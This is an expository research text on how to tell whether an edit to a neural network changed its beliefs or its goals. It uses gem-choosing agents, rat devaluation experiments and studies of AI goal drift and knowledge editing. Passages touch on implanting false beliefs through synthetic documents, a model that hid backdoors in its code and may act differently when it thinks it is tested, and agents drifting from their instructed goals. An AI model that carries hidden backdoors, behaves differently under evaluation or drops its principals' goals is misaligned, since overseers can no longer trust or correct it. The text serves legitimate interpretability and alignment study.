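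A stubborn belief or a fading desire could still lead a researcher to classify an edit wrongly. Sobel and Copp suggest that beliefs and desires probably differ in a range of roles, including the inferences they support. If so, she should test more than one role, not just persistence.

### States with both directions of fit

Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that some representations both describe the world and direct action. When a bee follows another bee's dance, she acquires an inner state that represents where the nectar is and directs her flight there. Millikan sees no need to credit the bee with a belief about the nectar, a desire to collect it and a decision to set off.

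Smith called a state with both directions of fit "plain incoherent", since the same perception would have to make it both disappear and persist. Bromwich answers that the two directions can concern different things. A belief that adultery is wrong would disappear if the believer found a decisive reason to think it false. Until then, it disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. The bee's state could work in the same way, guiding her to a flower bed until she finds no nectar there. *Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014) argues that nothing can have both directions of fit, though its immediate target is a debate about social institutions.

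If a network has states like the bee's, some edits will be neither belief edits nor goal edits. Changing the location in the bee's inner state would change both where she takes the nectar to be and where she tries to go. She would give up the new destination on finding it empty, so the change would look like a belief edit when tested with contrary evidence. But she may have no separate ranking of outcomes that the edit left unchanged.

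Predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy, treats beliefs and goals as one kind of thing. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts what will happen, and when a prediction is wrong, it can either revise the prediction or act to make it come true. One robot built to shake hands works on a similar principle. It starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go, and a single parameter controls how far it revises that expectation when the other person's hand moves differently. At a low setting, the robot does not revise its expectation and its handshake is forceful, while at a high setting it revises completely and its handshake is limp.

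Suppose two such robots each expect a squeeze of strength 10 and feel one of strength 4. The first revises away nine tenths of the gap, so its expectation falls to 4.6. The second revises away only one tenth, so its expectation falls only to 9.4, and it squeezes harder to make up most of the difference. The stored 10 works much like a belief in the first robot and much like a goal in the second, so changing it to 6 would be a belief edit in one and a goal edit in the other. Changing only the parameter that sets how much of the gap is revised away could turn the belief into a goal without changing what it represents. If that parameter is set halfway, neither word fits well.

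Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, applies the idea to intelligent agents in general. He suggests treating a goal as a goal-model, which is the same type of thing as a world model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. It then makes sense to talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, which it does not if the goal is a utility function. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he does not know what a world model is. He is also dissatisfied with defining one as whatever generates predictions of observations, which he compares to defining a parliament as whatever generates laws.

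If these views are right, the form of a stored state may not show whether it is a belief or a goal, but a researcher could still find out how the agent responds when the state doesn't match the world. For example, a chat model might steer away from a certain subject. We might say that it wants its character to avoid the subject, or that it strongly expects the character to avoid it. These descriptions would be equivalent if the model always kept the expectation and produced text to match it, but not if it readily dropped the expectation after reading examples in which the character discussed the subject freely.

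### Two tests and a persistence check

In test one, the researcher holds the evidence fixed, giving the agent no new information about its surroundings between the edit and the test, and checks whether its ranking of outcomes has changed. She must offer the outcomes directly, so that the agent's beliefs about how to get them don't affect its choice. For the gem agents, she can put a spare red gem and a spare blue gem on a table and let the agent take one. Using the gems from behind the doors could reveal where they had been.

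An agent may want a gem only to sell it. If it came to believe that blue gems fetch more money, it would change what it takes from the table, although its success criterion would still be to get as much money as possible. The researcher should therefore offer outcomes that the agent values for their own sake, as far as she can identify them.

In test two, she holds the success criterion fixed and checks whether the agent's account of the world has changed. The simplest way is to ask the agent where the red gem is, since what it wants should not affect a sincere answer. If the agent follows instructions, she can instead set the criterion herself by telling it to fetch the red gem. It will then go to the door where it believes the red gem is, whichever gem it would have preferred.

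For the persistence check, the researcher shows the agent evidence against the belief that the edit may have implanted. In the gem game, she opens the doors, lets the agent see that red is on the left, closes them and lets it choose again. This check has to come last because it would spoil the other two tests. If the agent went right only because it believed red was there, it should now go left, but if it went right because it wants the blue gem, it should go right again.

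A strong belief can survive one piece of contrary evidence and so be mistaken for a goal. Suppose the agent gets only a glimpse behind the doors, and each glimpse is accurate 99 per cent of the time. A glimpse of red on the left raises the belief-edited agent's probability for that arrangement from 0.1 to about 0.92, which is enough to send it left. But if a stronger edit had lowered the probability to 0.0001, one glimpse would raise it only to about 0.01, and the agent would still go right. A second independent glimpse would raise it to 0.495, just short of what the agent needs to change doors, and a third would raise it to 0.99.

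The researcher can therefore learn more by giving the evidence in stages. With the randomness used earlier (β = 0.5), the agent with the stubborn belief goes right 98 per cent of the time both before any glimpse and after one, but only 51 per cent after two and 2 per cent after three. The goal-edited agent's rate of going right rises from 96 to 98 per cent after one glimpse of red on the left. It already thought that red was probably there, so the glimpse makes it surer that the blue gem is on the right.

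An agent will keep its false belief however many glimpses it gets if it gives the true arrangement a probability of exactly zero or dismisses everything it sees as a trick. The researcher could still find the false belief by asking the agent where red is. A desire like Sue's would cause the opposite error, because a new goal might fade when the agent learned that it was hard to achieve. The researcher can guard against this by repeating the choice on the table after the check.

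### What each gem agent would do

Each of the four edits in the table makes an agent open the right door instead of the left. The belief edit, the swap of values and the state-dependent change of goal come from the gem game. The fourth acts directly on the choice of door, forcing the agent to go right without changing its beliefs or values. A steering vector that only made the output "right" more likely would be an example.

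| Edit | Takes from the table | Says red is on the | After seeing red on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief edit | red | right | goes left |
| Goal edit (values swapped) | blue | left | goes right |
| Edit that forces "go right" | red | left | goes right |
| State-dependent goal edit | red | left | goes left |

The belief-edited agent takes the red gem from the table because the edit did not change its values, and it says that red is on the right because it now believes so. Once it sees red on the left, it goes left, because it wanted the red gem all along.

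Swapping the values makes the agent take the blue gem. The swap doesn't change its beliefs, so it correctly says that red is probably on the left. Seeing red there only confirms this, and the agent goes to the right to get the blue gem.

The agent with the forced choice takes red from the table and says that red is on the left, as it would have before the edit. It still goes right after seeing red on the left, and so gets the gem it likes less. The persistence check alone can't distinguish it from the agent with the swapped values. The researcher could also tell them apart by moving the red gem to the right and letting both agents see it there. The agent with the swapped values would now go left to get blue, while the agent with the forced choice would go right again. Smith's definition includes this difference, because a desire must both last and dispose the agent to bring something about.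 The forced choice meets only the first condition, since the agent isn't using it to get anything.

The agent with the state-dependent goal still prefers red to blue and has the same beliefs as before, so it takes red and says that red is on the left. It went right at first only because it cares far more about what it gets if red is on the right. Seeing red on the left rules that possibility out, so the agent goes left.

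The edit made this agent's success criterion give much more weight to one arrangement than to the other, but choosing between two gems on a table does not reveal that weighting. A researcher who ran only tests one and two would get the same results as for the agent with the forced choice, with no change in its choice of gem or its account of the world. She might wrongly conclude that the edit had changed neither its goal nor its beliefs. The unedited agent would also give the results red, left and left, so the only sign of this edit is that the agent opened the right door before it saw the gems.

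The state-dependent agent differs from the belief-edited one only in what it says about the red gem. The researcher might try to make the answer more trustworthy by offering a prize for accuracy that was worth 1 to the agent before the edit. For the state-dependent agent, the prize is now worth 1/9 if red is on the left and 9 if red is on the right. Saying "left" has an expected value of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and saying "right" has an expected value of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so the agent says "right" although it believes that red is on the left. The prize has turned the question into a bet, and because the two agents accept exactly the same bets, their answers no longer differ.

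No other bet will separate the agents either, since they agree on the value of every option. The researcher needs evidence of their beliefs that does not come from their choices, unless she assumes something about their values, such as that a prize is worth the same wherever the red gem is. An answer that no prize depends on can provide this evidence, but only if the agent reports what it believes instead of picking the answer whose consequences it prefers.

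## Testing whether the success criterion changed

The gem agents could take a gem straight from the table without needing any beliefs about doors, so their choice showed which gem they valued. Psychologists have tested rats in a similar way since the early 1980s. Their experiments also show that how hard an animal works for a food can be a poor guide to whether the animal still wants it.

### Rats that refuse a food but still work for it

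In 1981, Adams and Dickinson tested whether rats press a lever because they want the food it brings. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then repeatedly ate pellets and was made ill by an injection of lithium chloride, while a control group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets than the controls. When both groups had the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food, the first group also pressed less. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

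Withholding the food gave both groups the same chance to learn that the lever no longer delivered pellets. If pellets had arrived, a rat might have pressed less simply because pressing had just brought it something nasty. Without them, the difference between the groups had to come from what the rats had learned about the pellets beforehand.

The control group needs the same food and the same drug. In *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like*, one group had 50 sugar pellets for ten minutes in an empty cage, and then both groups were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The next day, the control group had the same access to pellets, and both groups were injected with harmless salt water. All the rats therefore had the same food and injections, but only the first group had pellets just before falling ill. Later, the researchers again offered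 every rat 50 pellets in an empty cage and measured how many it ate.

This last step is the consumption test, which measures how much the rat values the food without using the lever. Lever pressing alone can wrongly suggest that a rat wants the food as much as before. The rats in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* had one lever for saccharin and another for cocaine. For one group, drinking saccharin led to illness on three days, and their intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. In a test without rewards, these rats pressed no differently from the controls, and both groups still favoured the saccharin lever. Psychologists call an action a habit if it continues after its outcome has lost its value.

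*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes rats that pressed the lever as much as before, even though they ate less of the food both in their home cages and in the box with the lever. These rats therefore didn't keep pressing because they disliked the food only in the place where it had made them ill.

An aversion to a food can also reduce one action aimed at getting it without reducing another. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with an aversion to the food visited the food tray at 0.39 times their usual rate during a test without food, against 1.09 times for the controls. Earlier doses of amphetamine did not change this, but they left some of the rats pressing the lever as if the food had kept its value. When pressing brought food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than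 the controls, whether or not they had received amphetamine.

A psychologist who devalues a food knows that its value has changed and tests whether an action depends on that value. A researcher studying an edited network has already seen the action change and wants to find out whether the value changed too. The consumption test is the most useful part of the experiment for this researcher.

### Offering the outcomes directly

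Suppose a language model orders its user's morning drink through an app. It has always ordered tea, but after an edit it orders coffee. The edit may have made the model believe that the café has run out of tea, or made it rank coffee above tea.

The researcher tells the agent that a cup of tea and a cup of coffee are ready on the counter and asks it to hand one over. If it hands over tea, the edit probably changed a belief about how to get tea. If it hands over coffee, a mistake about stock or menus can't be the reason.

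The agent might pick coffee only because the researcher mentioned it first. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, list option order among the answer-format features that can distort a model's score, and they recommend varying it. The edit might also have made the word "coffee" more likely in any sentence, without affecting what the agent does with the drink. To guard against this, the researcher can label the cups A and B and describe their contents without using the word. She should also test the agent in the setting where it normally works, since a network may rank outcomes differently there than in a quiz.

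### Watching when the agent stops

A success criterion also determines when a task counts as done. The researcher can have the café deliver tea whatever the agent orders, and see whether the agent reports the task finished or tries again. An agent that ordered coffee only because it believed the tea had run out should accept the tea, while one whose goal is coffee should report the wrong drink or reorder. If the edit only made the agent press the coffee button once, it may well stop after that, whatever arrives.

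The agent also learns from the delivery that the café has tea, so this test covers only its decision to stop or continue. If it orders tea the next day, it may be doing so because the delivery corrected its belief.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how determined models were to reach a goal by looking at when they stopped working towards it. The models stacked simulated blocks. In one task, a tower of up to 15 blocks fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. In another, the model had to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements and could stop measuring at any time. Each further measurement improved the estimate less than the one before, so a model that kept measuring was doing more work for a smaller improvement.

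Models took significantly fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was only the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Its towers were uneven. An agent that stops measuring sooner after an edit may therefore have a lower standard for a good tower, or it may have the same standard but be less willing to spend effort meeting it. It may also have come to believe that more measurements wouldn't help.

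Continuing to work is ambiguous too, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counting an agent's measurements does not show whether it persisted deliberately or out of habit. They also point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage measuring the blocks carefully. A change in when the agent stops is therefore better evidence about its success criterion if the agent rejects one finished result and accepts another that took the same effort.

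### Changing the route without making it harder

The researcher can also give the agent a different app, where coffee is under another menu and the old sequence of taps would order soup. If the agent still orders coffee, the edit did not simply fix a sequence of taps. If she changes the route several times and the agent always orders coffee, a false belief about one particular menu is also unlikely to be the explanation.

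Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test in their grid of walls and open squares. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grid, and swapped the starting point and the target. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none produced a statistically significant difference in how well the model navigated. The model seems to have followed the target rather than a particular direction or corner.

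Making the grid larger or adding walls lowered the share of moves that were best for reaching the target. If a researcher edited the model and then tested it only in a large maze, the model might miss the target because it could not find the way, and she might wrongly conclude that reaching the target was no longer its goal. To avoid this mistake, the new route should be as difficult as the old one.

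Everitt and colleagues tried to correct for competence by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully. They define

goal-directedness = (actual − random)/(best within its abilities − random)

where each term is an expected score on the task. They estimated the model's abilities from separate, smaller tasks, such as measuring a single block. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than acting at random.

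For example, suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 15 centimetres high on average. A model that could build an 18-centimetre tower builds a 17-centimetre one, so its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. After an edit, it builds a 16-centimetre tower. If it could still have built an 18-centimetre one, its score has fallen to about 0.33, and it is making less use of what it can do. But if the edit damaged its measuring so that the tallest tower it can build is now 16.5 centimetres, its score is (16 − 15)/(16.5 − 15), which is still about 0.67, and it is making as much use of what it can do as before.

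Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Neither performed perfectly on a task that required planning and then building two towers, but both scored very high because they built about as well as their abilities allowed.

The correction assumes that the smaller tasks show what a model can do. If a model holds back on those as well, it will seem less able than it is, and its score will be too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so it cannot show what else a model is pursuing or why it pursues that goal less. In one experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed worse after being told "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The model may have done worse because it believed this claim about the world, or the sentence may have directly reduced the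 weight it gave to the task.

Looking at where a model goes, instead of how well it does, can also leave its beliefs and goals hard to tell apart. Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid that had no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. When one of two equally short paths contained a key, the model collected it in about 67 per cent of runs. It may have valued keys a little for their own sake, expected a key to be useful later, as keys usually are in games, or moved towards the key without any expectation at all. A researcher could offer the model a choice between two finished runs, identical except that one includes the key. Choosing the run with the key would be better evidence that the model valued it, because there would be nothing left to unlock.

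### Comparing the edited agent with a copy

Adams and Dickinson had to use different rats as a control group, but a researcher can copy a network exactly, edit one copy and use the other as the control. Schulz and Scheuber recommend testing both copies under the same conditions and over repeated runs, because a model's output is partly random and identical copies may behave differently.

If both copies of the drinks agent hand over coffee 30 per cent of the time and each is run 100 times, their results will differ by more than about 13 percentage points in roughly one comparison in 20. A rise from 30 cups of coffee to 36 could therefore easily happen by chance, but a rise from 30 to 80 would be very unlikely to.

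The comparison shows that the edit made a difference, but not which part of the edit did. Further training can change a model whatever its content, for instance by making it forget other things. Schulz and Scheuber suggest training another copy on neutral data for the same number of steps, as a control like the unpaired injections in the rat experiment.

An edit can also damage a model in general. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a control for the same problem in rats. Each rat learned to work for both food pellets and a vanilla-sucrose solution, and the researchers paired only one of them with illness. A rat that felt unwell all the time would work less for both. The researcher with the drinks agent can likewise include choices unrelated to tea or coffee, such as one between a sandwich and a salad. If those change just as much, she has little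 reason to think that the edit specifically affected the agent's ranking of drinks.

### Making an outcome worthless on purpose

Schulz and Scheuber, who are interested in compulsive behaviour, also propose a devaluation experiment for a machine but have not run it. In an earlier study by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did. But they were more likely than healthy people to keep responding for rewards they had been told were now worthless. Two rival explanations are that the patients have a weak grasp of which response earns which outcome, and that repetition has made their habits too strong.

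In the proposed experiment, an agent learns from rewards to give particular responses to particular cues. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson withheld the pellets. If habit causes continued responding for the worthless outcome, only the copy with long training should continue, and it should still do well on a test of which response earns which outcome. If poor knowledge of outcomes is the cause, both copies should continue, and both should do badly on that test.

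The experimenters could make the outcome worthless by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has any value. If they remove the reward silently, the agent has to learn of the change from experience. If the agent cannot perform its trained responses during that phase, just as the rats have no access to the lever, the lack of reward cannot weaken those responses directly. Telling the agent requires no further training. It gives the agent evidence, which works only if the agent understands it, believes it and connects it with the outcome.

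Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some participants received shocks after seeing a certain face, some watched another person receive them, and others were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups reacted to the face in the same way when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, only those who had received or watched the shocks reacted. An agent that has been told an outcome is worthless might act like one that has found it unrewarding, but for a different reason. A language model could also behave the way its training text suggests a person would after hearing such news.

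Devaluation would be a useful follow-up test for the drinks agent. Suppose it hands over coffee at the counter, and the researcher then tells it that all of today's coffee is contaminated. If it stops ordering coffee, its orders depended on how much it thought the coffee was worth. If it keeps ordering coffee but stops handing it over, the edit may have installed something like a habit as well. Schulz and Scheuber warn that researchers can learn little from behaviour in such simple tasks, because a machine can solve them in many ways. They therefore propose also silencing the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response, and checking whether the agent again responds to changes in the outcome's worth. This requires finding such a part and separating it from the rest.

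### A stated goal and the shares an agent buys

Reading an agent's instructions or asking it about its goal is not enough to establish what that goal is, as Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They made four models portfolio managers in a simulated stock market and gave each a goal, such as maximising profits. The models then received news articles and emails that pushed them towards an opposing goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. None of these messages directly told a model to change its goal. The researchers scored what the models bought, partly because a model's account of its own goals may not be accurate.

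The drift score compares each run with a baseline run of the same model without pressure. If a model put 80 per cent of its available money into shares that suited its goal during the baseline run, but only 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. When the prompt asked for profits, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models. When the prompt asked for low emissions and the messages argued for profits, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The original goal was still in the prompt in every run, so anyone who read only the prompt would have been badly wrong about what most of the models bought.

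A more forceful prompt, which described the goal as the model's only goal and instructed it to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every model. In another set of runs, the models first had to pursue one goal as a temporary step towards another. The longer they did so, the more they failed to switch back.

A model's behaviour can drift without its success criterion changing. The emails came from the fund's stakeholders and employees, who were unhappy with its direction. A model that wanted to serve the fund's owners might have concluded that they now cared more about emissions, and bought investments accordingly. Arike and colleagues deliberately make no claims about the models' internal states, so the experiment leaves open whether the models' criterion changed or only their beliefs about what the owners wanted.

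### When a new ranking follows from a belief

The drinks agent could be choosing coffee only as a means to another goal, just as the gem agent wanted gems only to sell them. If its instruction is to give the user whatever she wants, and the edit made it believe she wants coffee, it will hand over coffee even with both cups on the counter. It will also send back tea and find coffee in any app, so it will behave as if the edit had changed its goal.

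The same difficulty arises with the rats. Balleine and colleagues considered two explanations for why illness makes a rat work less for sucrose. The rat may have learned that sucrose leads to illness, which would give it a new belief about sucrose but leave its preference for being well unchanged. Or the sucrose may have become unpleasant to taste, which the rat discovers only when it tastes it again.

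If the rat has learned to expect illness, one bout of illness after drinking sucrose should reduce its lever pressing. If the illness has instead changed how sucrose tastes to the rat, it should press as before until it tries the sucrose again. In several experiments, only rats that had tasted the sucrose again pressed less, which supports the second explanation. But Rescorla found in the 1990s that rats reduced an action after a single pairing with illness, without tasting the reward again.

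Balleine and colleagues suggest the difference depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sucrose. Half had an injection straight afterwards that made them ill, and the others had the same injection six hours later. In a test the next day without sucrose, the rats injected straight away performed the final action less often than the others, but the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the earlier action but made no difference to the final one.

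So even if the taste has changed, the rat has to learn that the sucrose is now unpleasant before it stops performing the earlier action. Thirst can work the same way. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found that making rats less thirsty reduced their work for a sweet drink only if they had already tried the drink while less thirsty. Other desires seem to need no such experience. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts these findings with a case in which rats eagerly approached a stick they associated with salt water as soon as they were short of salt.

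If a network also relies on stored estimates of what outcomes are worth, a goal edit might not affect its longer plans until it encounters the outcome again, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the edit had failed. The researcher could test whether this delay matters by running the direct choice before and after the encounter, though the encounter also gives the network new evidence.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave a formal version of the drinks problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now usually call such problems assistance games. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both their actions, and a quantity θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these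 probabilities as it watches what the person does.

For the drinks agent, θ is either tea or coffee. The reward is 1 if the user gets the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. Before the edit, the agent gives probability 0.9 to tea, so the expected value is 0.9 for handing over tea and 0.1 for coffee. The edit lowers the probability of tea to 0.2, so the expected values become 0.2 and 0.8. The agent now ranks coffee above tea, but the reward rule has not changed.

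In this example, the criterion is that the user gets what she wants, and the agent believes that coffee currently satisfies it. The direct choice detects a change in either the criterion or that belief. By the definitions used here, this edit is a belief edit, because the user's wishes are part of the world that the agent's beliefs describe.

### Restoring the evidence about the further end

Once the direct choice has shown a new ranking, the researcher can look for a further goal that might explain it, and then give the agent evidence about that goal. Suppose she shows the agent a note saying that the user wants tea, and such notes are right nine times in ten. The agent's probability that the user wants tea rises from 0.2 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The agent will go back to handing over tea if it was trying to please the user all along, but it will still hand over coffee if the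 edit made it value coffee whatever the user wants.

She can also show it evidence that the user wants orange juice. An agent trying to please the user should then offer juice, which it didn't offer before or after the edit. A switch to juice is more informative than a return to tea, because an agent might go back to tea out of habit.

A language model may take the note as an instruction. A model that had come to value coffee for its own sake might then hand over tea to comply, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the edit had changed only a belief. A record of the user's recent orders is less likely to be taken as an instruction, though a model trained to be helpful could respond to it in the same way.

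If the agent keeps handing over coffee, it may believe that the note is out of date or forged, so the researcher should again give the evidence in stages. The agent may also have a goal that the researcher hasn't considered, such as keeping the user awake for a long drive. She can test that by telling the agent that the drive is cancelled. But somebody can always suggest another goal, and another belief that connects it with coffee, so no series of tests will rule out every such explanation.

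The edit could also have changed how the agent defines what the user wants. Perhaps it used to give her whatever she asked for, and now gives her what it thinks she would choose after a good night's sleep. Its standard for success would then be different, even though it would still say it was giving her what she wants and might change its choice of drink in response to evidence about her sleep. In the formal version, this could be a different reward function or a different assumption about how her words reveal θ, and the choice of drink alone may not show which.

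Restoring the evidence for rats would mean letting them eat the food repeatedly without falling ill. Their appetite would probably return whether they had feared illness or disliked the taste, since eating safely should weaken both the fear and the dislike. The return of the original ranking therefore shows only that experience can reverse the change. A researcher needs other evidence, such as the tests with a second taste, to find out what the experience altered.

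She can still answer the narrower question of whether the agent would return to tea given the kind of evidence it is likely to meet at work. For the model that hid backdoors in its code, that evidence would be the ordinary signs of a real customer.

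## Testing whether the world model changed

Suppose the drinks agent now orders coffee because an edit made it believe that the café has run out of tea. That belief should affect more than its own orders. If a visitor wants tea, the agent should send her to another café, and if it writes the café's shopping list, it should include tea. If it then sees a waiter carry a pot of tea to the next table, it should go back to ordering tea. An edit that only made the model write "the café has run out of tea" whenever tea came up would have none of these effects.

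### Consequences of an edited fact

Early tests of knowledge editing mainly checked that the model completed the edited sentence and its paraphrases with the new fact, and that unrelated facts had stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should also test facts that follow from the edit. They built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits with questions about each one.

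One edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas, and include Nicholas's profession when listing those of Prince's siblings. It should also include Nicholas when asked for the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling, and give the same name for his mother as before.

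Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models, and found that the methods could change the fact itself but did badly on most of the other questions. Newer methods have very uneven results. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for 100 edits to well-known subjects, including edits made with AlphaEdit, a recent method that changes the weights directly. AlphaEdit got every question with an alias right and preserved every other answer of the Tyka Nelson kind, but it got only 21 per cent of the logical consequences right. It scored zero on questions that reach the edited subject through something else, like the one about Paisley Park Records. A researcher who tested only aliases would think the edit had worked perfectly.

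These scores also leave out some failures. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the benchmark only scores an edit's consequences if the edit passes an initial check. In the paper's comparison, each score was based on between 18 and 99 edits. A method that failed on most edits could still score well on the few that worked.

### What a rational agent would conclude

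A test of consequences needs a right answer to each question, and often nobody knows it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If a model learns that an animal is a vertebrate, it should revise the probability that the animal is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The right revision also depends on what the model already believed, so a strange answer after an edit may follow reasonably from a strange background belief.

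Hase and colleagues use Bayesian revision as their standard, meaning that an agent's new probabilities should follow from its earlier ones and the new evidence, as the gem agents' did when they glimpsed what was behind the doors. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for an ordinary chatbot, so the researchers trained language models from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After each edit, they compared the language model's probabilities for related facts with the Bayesian model's. The two consistently differed, because the edits carried over poorly to other relevant beliefs.

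They also ask why a little training on one sentence should trigger whatever process a model uses to revise its beliefs. If the training doesn't trigger that process, even a real change of belief may have little effect on related beliefs. The same may be true when beliefs are stored in fragments.

### Facts implanted by training on documents

*Believe It or Not* compares three ways of implanting a false claim in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and training on synthetic documents. The 24 claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. This removes some of the doubt about what would follow from the claim, because the description can specify, for example, whether the new law of gravity changes the length of a year.

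The researchers then gave the models tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, which would be higher because hotter ovens wear out sooner. The prompted models and the document-trained models used most of the false claims, though they used the most absurd ones less, while the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use the false claims.

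The prompted and document-trained models behaved differently under pressure. In one test, the researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models usually kept it unless it was absurd, and some tried to persuade the second model of it. When the researchers made a document-trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, its belief hardly changed.

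*Believe It or Not* treats this resistance as a sign of deep belief. But a belief should change in response to good evidence, and a state that never changed would look like a goal in the persistence check. Someone who knows that cakes bake at 350°F shouldn't change her mind because a stranger insists on 450°F, but she should reconsider after watching several cakes come out well at 450°F. An argument from another model, like the stranger's insistence, is only weak evidence about ovens. A researcher can compare how much evidence it takes to overturn the implanted belief and an ordinary belief that the model holds equally firmly.

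The same document-trained model can also seem to believe a claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, using 200 general-knowledge questions, and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and searched for any direction in its activations that separated truth from falsehood. The resulting probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted through document training, including all those about events after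 the model's training data ended.

When a probe detects a claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probes detected this difference.

### Going along with a claim

Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt was the best way to get the right ripple effects. But in *Believe It or Not*, models readily dropped claims introduced by prompting. A model can work out what would follow from a claim without believing it, just as the reader of a detective story can work out who had the key. Correct ripple effects may therefore show only that the model can reason well from a supposition.

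*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to turn such suppositions into beliefs. The researchers trained a model on documents about thousands of facts, and each document began with its fact in a tag. They hoped the model would then believe any new fact placed in the tag. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the fact and never cited the tag as its source. On simple questions about facts not in the training documents, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts.

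The researchers then rewarded the model for using the facts without mentioning the tag, which raised its success rate on some tests. But the model could earn this reward by learning not to mention the tag, without believing the facts any more than before. So they also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they make more likely, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. For false facts in the tag, these words were far weaker in the trained model than in the original, and about as weak as for true facts. Even so, when a user challenged the facts, the trained model gave them up more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact did.

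The researchers make no claim about belief when the tagged fact concerns the model's own situation, because they measured only behaviour there. A model could behave the same way whether it believed such a fact or only went along with it. The same problem applies to the model that hid backdoors in its code, since the belief in question is whether it is being tested.

### Forecasts of the agent's own actions

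Even if the edited agent sincerely believes something new, the edit may have changed only its goal. An agent forecasts what will happen next by combining its world model with its plans. A goal edit changes the plans, so it changes the forecast too.

The table shows which questions avoid this problem by comparing the most likely answers from the original gem agent, the one whose belief the researcher reversed, and the one whose values she swapped.

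| Question | Before any edit | After the belief edit | After the goal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the red gem? | left | right | left |
| If a visitor opened the right door, which gem would she see? | blue | red | blue |
| Which door will be open in a minute? | left | right | right |
| Which gem will you be holding? | red | red | blue |

The third answer changes after either edit, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The fourth changes only after the goal edit. A researcher who asked only the last two questions would count more changed answers after the goal edit than after the belief edit.

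The effects of the goal edit can spread much further. The agent that wants blue expects the red gem to be in the room tonight and the next visitor to find it there. It correctly infers both from what it knows and what it plans to do.

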